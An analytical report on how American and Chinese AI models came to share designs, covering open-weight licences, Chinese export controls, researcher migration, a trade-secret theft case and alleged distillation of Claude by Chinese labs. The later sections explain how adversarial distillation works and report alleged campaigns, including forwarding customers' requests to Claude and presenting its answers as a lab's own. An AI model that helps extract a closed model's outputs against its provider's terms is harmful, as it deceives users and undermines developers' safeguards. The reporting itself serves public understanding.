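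Openness also makes it easier to use Chinese models without trusting their developers. An American company that won't send its data to China can run an open Chinese model on its own servers or rent it from an American host. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their weights and architectures, but gained trust, brand recognition and users around the world. Z.ai lost $694 million in 2025 on revenue of $107 million, though openness can explain only part of that loss.

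Executives in both countries have said that openness helps them recruit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that open source gives a company cultural appeal. Zuckerberg told investors the same year that people want to work on widely adopted open systems, and that this helps Meta hire. Neither gave figures, and both had a business interest in making the claim.

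Other companies earn money from what people buy alongside a model. Nvidia is betting that customisable models will increase demand for its chips and software, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Amazon and Alibaba sell cloud computing, which customers need to run a large model even if the weights are free. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not its business.

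OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so releasing the best ones would undercut their main product. Axios adds that both are preparing to list on the stock market at valuations that depend on frontier AI remaining scarce. Google, however, keeps Gemini closed despite having advertising and cloud businesses, while Moonshot and Z.ai release weights even though they also sell access. Market position may explain the difference, since Moonshot had few foreign customers to lose when it released K2 and Google has many.

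Competition between the countries adds a political motive. Fortune (2026) reports that in an August essay, Zuckerberg presented open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, and asked Washington for support. In July, when a US ban on Chinese models looked possible, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it and shared an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity were among the signatories, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also indicated that he did not support a ban. Several of these companies had commercial reasons too. Nvidia gains from open models from any country that run on its chips, and Microsoft offers Kimi K3 to its cloud customers on a catalogue page, *FW-Kimi-K3*.

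Both governments have encouraged open weights, but mostly after their companies had begun releasing them. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that open models could become global standards and had geostrategic value, but it left the choice to developers. The plan cannot have prompted gpt-oss, which OpenAI had announced in March. China's 2021 five-year plan supported open-source software in general. The State Council's AI+ plan called for open-source projects with international influence in August 2025, two years after Alibaba began releasing Qwen weights. It also encouraged universities to count open-source work towards students' credits.

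In July 2026 President Xi Jinping championed open-source AI at a summit in Shanghai and promised to help developing countries build up their AI capabilities. Open models are therefore part of Chinese diplomacy, which gives Beijing a reason to keep them available even when its security officials would prefer not to.

### Openness within each country

Some Chinese flagship models have never been open. In 2025 Alibaba offered Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max only through its online services, while it released smaller Qwen models freely. ByteDance also has both open and closed models. In America, Thinking Machines has released its Inkling models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while AMD restricts Instella-MoE to research use.

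Moonshot's licences have become stricter as its models have improved. Kimi K2's licence, from July 2025, was the MIT licence with one extra clause. Any commercial product that used the model and had more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. The K3 licence, published a year later, keeps this clause, with the name updated, and adds another for companies that sell access to the model. If such a company and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million from any source over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Both clauses exempt internal use and use through Moonshot's own products or hosts it has certified.

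The newsletter Interconnected calls the new threshold "comically low", because nearly every cloud company that resells models is already above it. Moonshot presumably intended the threshold to cover them. K3 is so large that most customers will rent it rather than run it themselves, and Moonshot can now ask the hosts for a share of the revenue. Most hosts on OpenRouter initially charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The matching prices would be consistent with revenue sharing, though K3 may simply be too expensive to run for anyone to charge much less.

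The French company Mistral also restricted its Devstral 2 coding model, which it released in December 2025 under a licence that gave no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The table compares licences from six developers, using Raschka's gallery and, for Kimi K2 and Google's earlier licence, Willison's notes.

| Developer | Country | Earlier licence | Later licence |
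|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | Modified MIT (Kimi K2, Jul 2025) | Kimi K3 License (Jul 2026) |
| Tencent | China | Apache 2.0 (Hy4 preview, Aug 2026) | Tencent Hy License 1.0 (Hy4, Nov 2026) |
| Z.ai | China | MIT (GLM-5.3-Flash, Aug 2026) | Not announced (GLM-5.4, Nov 2026) |
| DeepSeek | China | MIT (V4, Apr 2026) | MIT (V4.1-Flash, Sep 2026) |
| Google | US | Gemma licence (EmbeddingGemma, Sep 2025) | Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4 12B, Jun 2026) |
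| Nvidia | US | Nvidia's own licence (Nemotron 3 Ultra, Jun 2026) | OpenMDW 1.1 (smaller Nemotron models, Aug and Oct 2026) |

Google and Nvidia have moved from their own licences to standard permissive ones, while three of the four Chinese developers have moved away from permissive licences or have yet to choose a licence. However, the models are not equivalent, because those that Google and Nvidia released under permissive licences are small. Meta took much the same approach as Moonshot, putting Glimmer under Apache 2.0 but writing its own licence for the far larger Muse Spark Open. Companies in both countries seem to attach more conditions to the models that could earn them the most.

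### Beijing's limits on access

In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the talks, that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of the sources said the talks covered both open and closed models, and that any limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

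Reuters could not establish how the limits would work, but it pointed to a discussion in May where Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers of control. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced technology would undergo security reviews, and the most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or foreign use. Later in July, the Financial Times reported a narrower idea under which foreigners could still use the best models online but no longer download their weights, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Semafor noted that curbs could make it harder for Beijing to present its open models as a development tool for poorer countries.

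The formal proposal came on 16 October. Announcement 48, from the commerce and science ministries, would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of export-controlled technologies. Developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
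- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The condition on size matters most for now. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the computation limit, but lists four models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. A limit on computation alone would not cover K3 and other large mixture-of-experts models. A lab could avoid the condition on size by keeping its models just under 2 trillion parameters, though they might still fall under the ranking condition. Alibaba, however, said in September that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

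The draft is much less strict on open models than the July reports suggested. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that technology already in the public domain would be exempt, so K3's existing weights would stay available. New open-source releases might qualify for automatic authorisation. According to a ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, exports authorised this way could go ahead once the developer had registered them. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model online, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export.

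The comment period closed on 15 November, and five days later Akin still described the scope of the controls as unsettled. But the registration requirement took effect immediately. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) cites an account affiliated with state television, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. In ChinaTalk's view, the exemption for published technology gives labs a reason to release large models quickly, before the rules are final.

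Releases continued after the draft export ban appeared. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 4 November, and Tencent released Hy4's weights on 20 November. Alibaba, however, withheld the weights of its newest Qwen flagship. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* lists this among several signs that firms became more cautious about misuse after the draft. But Alibaba had also withheld its Max models in 2025, long before the proposal, so it may have had commercial reasons again. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* interprets the draft as Beijing showing that it can cut off the supply of open models, not as a decision to do so, which is consistent with the releases since then.

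### American products built on Chinese weights

A paper describes a model's design, but a lab that downloads the weights gets a working model, including whatever the model learned from unpublished training data. The lab can then spend its computing budget on improving that model instead of training one from scratch.

Fireworks, a Californian company that hosts models, based its September 2026 model, Ember-1, on Kimi K3. Ember-1 has the same architecture as K3 but was trained to leave out unnecessary reasoning. The developers ran more than 50 training experiments and 200 evaluations, according to *Fireworks AI lance Ember-1, un modèle d'IA spécialisé*. Ember-1 uses about 40% fewer tokens than K3 overall, and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, it matched K3's accuracy at full reasoning effort at much lower cost. In customers' own tests on coding work, it used 35% fewer tokens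 per task than K3 and completed at least as many tasks.

Nous Research, another American company, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and released the result in November. It trained on text alone and left the part of the model that processes images unchanged. The 64 layers of the language model have the same layout as Alibaba's.

The coding company Cursor did more to change its base model. It built a version of its Composer model on Kimi K2.5, and Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base. K2.5's licence requires products above a certain monthly revenue to display the model's name. Digital Applied (2026) notes that Cursor's revenue had reportedly passed $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month, which is about four times that threshold, and considers Cursor's compliance an open question.

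Many more American companies use Chinese models without training them further. In July 2026 Axios found that the five models with the most weekly tokens on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. This is good evidence that price-conscious developers choose Chinese models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for example, said it was switching to them to reduce costs. But the ranking doesn't measure Chinese models' share of all AI use, because OpenRouter's customers are developers who can easily switch models, including some outside the United States, and it leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from Anthropic. Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, adds that developers value the control they get from running and adapting a model themselves.

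American cloud companies have made this easier. Snowflake (2026) began offering K3 to selected customers in September, and Databricks also offers Kimi models. Databricks' terms forbid customers from using the models or their outputs to build anything that competes with them. K3's public licence has no such restriction, so a company that wants to train a rival on K3's answers would have more freedom if it downloaded the weights.

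Open releases can also influence models that labs train from scratch. A German-English model from July 2026 has exactly the same architecture as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, but its developers trained new weights on 26.7 trillion tokens they chose themselves. Software support probably also helps designs spread. Moonshot publishes instructions for running K3 with vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. Once such programs can run an unusual kind of attention, the next lab to adopt it has less engineering to do.

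## How much came from published research and moving researchers?

A lab that downloads another company's weights gets the trained model but not the method used to train it. It can learn the method by reading papers or hiring people who have done the work. Nearly all the design ideas that American and Chinese open models share could have come from published papers. Researchers who change employers probably matter more for data and training, but there is much less evidence for this.

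### What each side publishes

OpenAI once published the design of its best models. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters (175 billion), the number of layers (96) and the share of the training text that came from each source. OpenAI withheld all of this from its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Google described PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in similar detail in 2022, but has not done the same for its flagship Gemini models.

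Chinese labs now write many of the most detailed reports on large models. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) reviewed ten open-weight releases from January and February 2026, eight of them Chinese. He calls the reports from Moonshot, StepFun and Alibaba detailed, and notes that MiniMax released M2.5 without one. American companies that release weights, such as Arcee and Nvidia, publish reports too. Reporting differs between open and closed companies, and the difference follows national lines mainly because the strongest American labs are closed.

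OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read about DeepSeek's and Moonshot's methods and use them without telling anyone. Chinese labs can't read about the American companies' methods in the same way, and have learned instead from American research that is still public, such as the work behind Gated DeltaNet, Muon and multi-token prediction.

The nine shared attention and training components with known dates took a median of eight months after first publication to appear in a model abroad. That is about as long as one would expect a lab to take to read a paper, then plan and train a model. The figure leaves out ideas that never spread, so it makes adoption look faster than it usually is.

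Whole products seem to spread faster. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, estimates that Chinese equivalents appear roughly four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic launches a new model or feature. The estimate is an observer's impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that labs respond to a rival's product without waiting for a paper.

Rivals can also learn from a product what is worth trying. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek had considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet. OpenAI's o1 had a similar effect on reasoning research two years later.

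People in the field disagree about how original the Chinese work is. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, thinks that Chinese breakthroughs have optimised models but not developed their underlying principles. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs' papers contain genuine innovations that American researchers recognise. Both can be right, because most of the Chinese components that have spread abroad are innovations that make the transformer, which Google invented, cheaper to run or easier to train.

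### What a paper leaves out

A good technical report gives other labs an idea, some evidence that it works, and sometimes code. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5, for example, includes an ablation, an experiment that changes one choice and keeps the rest the same. Moonshot varied when it introduced images during pretraining and found that earlier was better. Other labs can use that result without paying for the experiment.

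Arcee's Trinity Large, released in January 2026, shows how far a newcomer can get with published parts. Arcee followed DeepSeek in using many small experts, but made them somewhat larger so that the model would run faster. The model's gated attention resembles Alibaba's, its mix of local and global layers resembles that in Ai2's Olmo 3, and the placement of its normalisation layers resembles that in Google's Gemma 3. In Arcee's own tests, the base model performed almost identically to Z.ai's older, similarly sized GLM-4.5. On the same day, Moonshot released K2.5, which is much stronger but also 2.5 times as large.

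Papers contain much less detail about data. Moonshot disclosed that it trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, but another lab can't learn from that which documents to collect or throw out. Such choices can matter more than the architecture. Nanbeige 4.1, a small Chinese model, has the same components as Meta's Llama 3.2 in slightly different proportions. Raschka attributes most of Nanbeige 4.1's improvement over its previous version to additional fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

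Labs also rarely publish their failures, so others may spend money repeating them. DeepSeek's account of its unsuccessful attempts at tree search is an exception. Engineers can't learn from papers alone all the skills needed to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, so the quickest way for a lab to get those skills is to hire someone who has them.

### Chinese-trained researchers in American labs

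Researchers who started out in China may work in American labs, return to China after time abroad, or never leave. The main source on all three groups is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute. For the first edition, MacroPolo randomly sampled 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and traced their 675 authors. It used the country of each person's first degree as a rough proxy for origin.

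*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) summarises the results. Researchers from China made up 29% of the authors, compared with 20% from the United States. Of the authors with first degrees from China, 56% were studying or working at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones.

When MacroPolo repeated the exercise for NeurIPS 2022, nearly half the authors came from China. Chinese institutions' share of all authors had risen from 11% to 28%, while the American share had fallen from 59% to 42%. More Chinese researchers were staying at home, but American institutions also relied on them more. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38% of the top researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, up from 27% in 2019. Conference papers are an imperfect guide to frontier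 labs because closed labs publish little of their core work.

Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment checked whether the 100 Chinese researchers in America from the 2019 sample had since gone home. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. Of those still in America, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The 87 had stayed through visa delays, pandemic travel bans and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed.

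The ten who went to China have had an influence out of proportion to their number, so the number of returnees is a poor measure of how much knowledge they brought back. Two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot in 2023.

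### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek relied mostly on people without American training. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public database of research, to look up everyone credited on the company's first five papers. Their June 2026 update, published by the Hoover Institution, adds the papers on V3.2 and V4. The key team in the table is the 31 people who worked on every paper.

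| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Key team only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |

The update also reports that 70.3% of the authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China, and presents this as an American failure to retain talent. But everyone in the sample wrote papers for a Chinese company, so a high share would be in China whatever the general rate of return. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in America and checked who left, which is a much better way to measure retention.

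Some of the details are doubtful because OpenAlex matches papers to people partly by name, and many Chinese researchers share a name. The American affiliations in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a cancer centre, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. The study also lists Liang Wenfeng as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, although according to published accounts he studied at Zhejiang University and worked in China.

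The key team's figures look unreliable too. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so the 31 members should be the same people in both years. The drop from 14 to 10 probably comes more from changes in the database than from changes in their careers.

Mixed-up names make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are, but other errors have the opposite effect. OpenAlex doesn't show that someone studied abroad if they took a master's degree there but published nothing. DeepSeek also credited 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff on the V3 paper, who are probably less likely than its researchers to have worked abroad. The share of home-trained staff could be some way above or below 54%.

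Even so, DeepSeek probably did not succeed mainly because researchers brought know-how back from the United States. Of the 49 authors with American ties in the 2025 study, 31 had spent only one year there. If returnees had been essential, a company with so few who had stayed longer should have struggled to invent multi-head latent attention or produce R1.

The figures don't rule out that Chinese researchers learned from Americans in other ways. A researcher in Hangzhou can read the same papers and run the same code as one in San Francisco, and can train at an American company without leaving China. Daya Guo, the first author of the *Nature* paper on R1, did part of his doctorate at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, but Zegart and Johnston's data list his time at Microsoft as spent in the United Kingdom.

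### Moves between named labs

A few senior researchers have moved directly from American labs to Chinese ones. In early 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to lead research at Seed, ByteDance's AI division. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, went to Tencent, which named him chief AI scientist in December 2025.

Tencent released Hy4 eleven months later. Its attention mechanism follows DeepSeek's published designs, so Tencent didn't need anyone from OpenAI for that part. Any knowledge Yao brought more likely went into the training, which outsiders can't inspect.

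Another researcher named Yao Shunyu helped develop Claude 3.7 Sonnet at Anthropic and moved to Google DeepMind in 2025. He gave Anthropic's "anti-China" statements as one reason, according to VietTimes' *Cựu kỹ sư OpenAI cáo buộc Anthropic*. Shengjia Zhao, who helped write OpenAI's technical documentation for o1, joined Meta the same year and became chief scientist of its Superintelligence Labs, according to 24tv.ua's *Ведущие китайские инженеры в области ИИ больше не могут выезжать за границу*. Jason Wei, who had worked on reasoning at OpenAI, also went to Meta.

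Meta launched the first Muse model in April 2026, so these hires had time to influence it. Moves like these could make the closed American labs' models resemble one another even if those labs published nothing. They can't explain a similarity with Chinese models unless the knowledge also reaches China.

### The Linwei Ding case

In the best-documented theft from an American AI company, prosecutors did not show that the stolen files had reached a frontier model. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on systems that connect thousands of AI chips. From May 2022 to April 2023, he copied confidential documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He took about 14,000 pages, in which prosecutors identified 105 trade secrets.

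Ding accepted a job as chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up in 2022 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, the following year. He told potential backers that it would replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding is appealing.

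The government said that Ding had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. But The Wire China reported from the trial that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone else. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even part of Google's system from the files. They dealt with chips, networking and data-centre software, which could help a company train a model but would not give it a model's architecture or training recipe.

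Messages from the trial also suggest that engineering experience doesn't transfer easily. A recruiter told Ding that Google had built most of its infrastructure itself, so its employees might not adapt well elsewhere. A Chinese investor rejected the pitch for Ding's start-up because it lacked technical detail. Ding told a business partner that confidentiality covered Google's documents, but not what an employee knew after leaving. He was only partly right, because the law can protect a memorised trade secret. But employees may take their general skills to a new job, so much of what a lab gains from a new hire is legal and leaves no court record.

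Courts also see only the thefts that someone detects, and others may well have gone unnoticed. Ding's copying method removed the labels that Google's security software checked for, and Google learned of his Beijing company only after an outside tip.

### Limits on travel, hiring and access

China has begun to restrict its leading AI researchers' travel abroad. In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that some AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to leave the country. By September the spouses and children of certain executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

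Rules that took effect on 15 September also allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Officials had grown more worried about losing technology after Meta bought the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later ordered Meta to unwind.

The most drastic American measure restricted access to models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone and cut off its own foreign employees.

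The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at all American labs from access to frontier models, but the industry objected and that month's executive order did not include the ban. Because so many of America's top researchers are Chinese graduates, such a ban could have removed much of the workforce from frontier projects.

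The companies have tightened security as well. Anthropic now requires its most sensitive training to run on computer clusters with strict access controls, and plans similar protection for research in order to guard its algorithmic secrets. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. Will DePue, a former OpenAI engineer, said in November that Anthropic doesn't like to hire Chinese people. But VietTimes cites a Chinese report that several graduates of a Wuhan university joined Anthropic this year.

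These limits affect people much more than papers, which researchers in both countries can still read. An analyst quoted in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects well-connected founders and researchers to keep moving, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder to move. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," he said, meaning unwritten know-how. If he is right, American and Chinese models may keep sharing published components while their training methods diverge.

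## How much came from distilling the other side's models?

Chinese labs can't read how OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trained their flagship models, but they can distil those models by training their own on the answers the American models give. American companies and the US government accuse Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale and without permission. There is now good evidence that several labs distilled American models. How much they gained is much less clear, because no outsider can compare one of their models with a copy trained without the American models' answers.

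### Learning from answers alone

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes a student model on them. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces the loss

L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to each token the teacher generated, given the text before it. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the text comes from a stronger model.

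A lab that has the teacher's weights can learn more from each answer, because it can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, as DeepSeek did when it merged its own specialists into V4. Suppose there are three possible next tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The lab with the weights sees all three numbers, while an outsider sees only the token the teacher wrote. The outsider would need about 230 samples from that same point to estimate the 0.3 with a standard error of 0.03. Training on text alone therefore pushes the student in the right direction on average, but it needs more data. One practical advantage of using only text is that the teacher and student can have different vocabularies.

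Closed reasoning models usually show users only a summary of their reasoning. The full reasoning is more useful as training data, and most of the recent allegations concern attempts to get it.

Besides supplying answers to imitate, a closed model can write practice tasks or grade the student model's own attempts, and the grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student trained this way can in principle become better than its teacher, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one.

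Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, which is uncontroversial. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, therefore distinguishes authorised distillation from the adversarial kind. It says that adversarial distillation is hard to discourage without also discouraging authorised distillation, because both use the same technique.

### How much a small dataset can teach

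Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. If we assume 2,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 32 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V4. Exchanges with coding agents can be much longer, but even at 20,000 tokens each, the total would be only 1%. The labs must have got most of their models' general knowledge elsewhere.

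Fine-tuning, however, needs far less data than pretraining. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples in the main fine-tuning stage of R1, so 16 million exchanges would fill 20 such sets. Much smaller sets can also have large effects. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere collected 1,000 difficult questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 27% to 50%.

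Distillation worked better than long reinforcement learning for a model that small. A Qwen base model of the same size scored 72.6% when DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's outputs, compared with 47% with reinforcement learning alone.

Weaker student models gain less from distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the student models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had learned ChatGPT's style and not its knowledge, and they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples hardly covered.

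The difference is probably in the base model. The Qwen model had already learned much of the mathematics it needed, and 1,000 examples taught it to use that knowledge in long, careful solutions. Chinese labs with strong base models are therefore well placed to benefit from distillation, but it can't account for all of their models' ability, because some of that ability was already in the base models.

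### What Anthropic alleges

Anthropic's counts of exchanges rose sharply during 2026. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The table compares the September counts with those from February. The last column converts the September counts to tokens, at 2,000 per exchange.

| Lab | Exchanges, February statement | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Tokens |
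|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July | 302 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 46 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 24 billion |
| Z.ai | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 7 billion |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 0.8 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – | – |
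| SenseTime | not named | no count | – | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, or 380 billion tokens. That is equal to about 1.2% of V4's pretraining data, twelve times the share in February, but it is spread over five companies, with Alibaba accounting for most of it. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that an earlier allegation against Alibaba involved 28.8 million exchanges.

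The labs used some of these exchanges for purposes other than giving a student model examples to copy. According to Anthropic, Z.ai used Claude to grade answers, filter data and write tasks, and most of its traffic went into cleaning up reasoning it had already collected. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude as a reward model and asked it for inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics.

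The most surprising allegation is that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and Anthropic says Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Real requests are valuable to a lab because they show what people want from a model, which invented prompts may miss.

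Alibaba also had Claude help with its research, including work on reinforcement-learning environments and model architecture. This is the only alleged activity through which a closed American model could have influenced the design of a Chinese one, because answers to ordinary prompts contain no information about layers or experts. Anthropic gives no example of a design that resulted from this work, and Claude's knowledge of architecture presumably comes largely from the same papers that Alibaba's engineers can read.

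Anthropic can count requests to its own service reliably, but it has published too little for outsiders to check which companies sent them. It says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. It also has a stake in the matter because it sells access to Claude and has long supported controls on chip exports to China. In February it argued that distillation strengthened the case for those controls.

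Anthropic has less direct evidence of what the labs did with the answers, since the training happened on their own computers. SenseTime is an exception, if Anthropic is right that the company used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor the training. MiniMax's timing also suggests that it wanted the answers for training. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. It would have had less reason to hurry if it only wanted to use Claude for office work.

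Some of the exchanges came too late to have shaped the models already released. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges took place in July, three months after it released V4, and the February statement attributed only 150,000 to it. Unless DeepSeek had much more data that Anthropic missed, Claude's answers were a tiny part of what went into V4. Anthropic also says Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba released its large Qwen3.5 model in February, before the period Anthropic counted, so Anthropic must mean earlier exchanges or later versions of that model.

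### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The US government's most specific accusation is that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote in a post on 22 July that the government had information that Moonshot had done so. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes the post at length, but the quoted passages contain no evidence that outsiders could examine.

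Moonshot had little time to distill Fable 5, which was available for about three days in June and fifteen in July before K3 came out. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026) and suspended it for all users on 12 June because of the US export controls. It restored access on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and described it as competitive with Fable (Gordon, Fortune, 2026).

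*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who mocked the accusation by congratulating the company on training a frontier model in 15 days. His count leaves out the days in June, and he was answering a claim that Kratsios did not make. Moonshot could hardly have pretrained K3 after 9 June, but a final round of fine-tuning can take days. If Moonshot had collected Fable's answers as fast as it allegedly forwarded requests to Claude, it would have had about 540,000 after 18 days, roughly two-thirds of the number of samples in R1's main fine-tuning set.

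This was possible, but there is little public evidence that it happened. Anthropic's September report says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. In Moonshot's case, nearly all the forwarded requests went to Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV said Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, but nobody has confirmed this. The government may have information it hasn't published. Judging by the public evidence, Moonshot is more likely to have trained K3 partly on Opus than partly on Fable.

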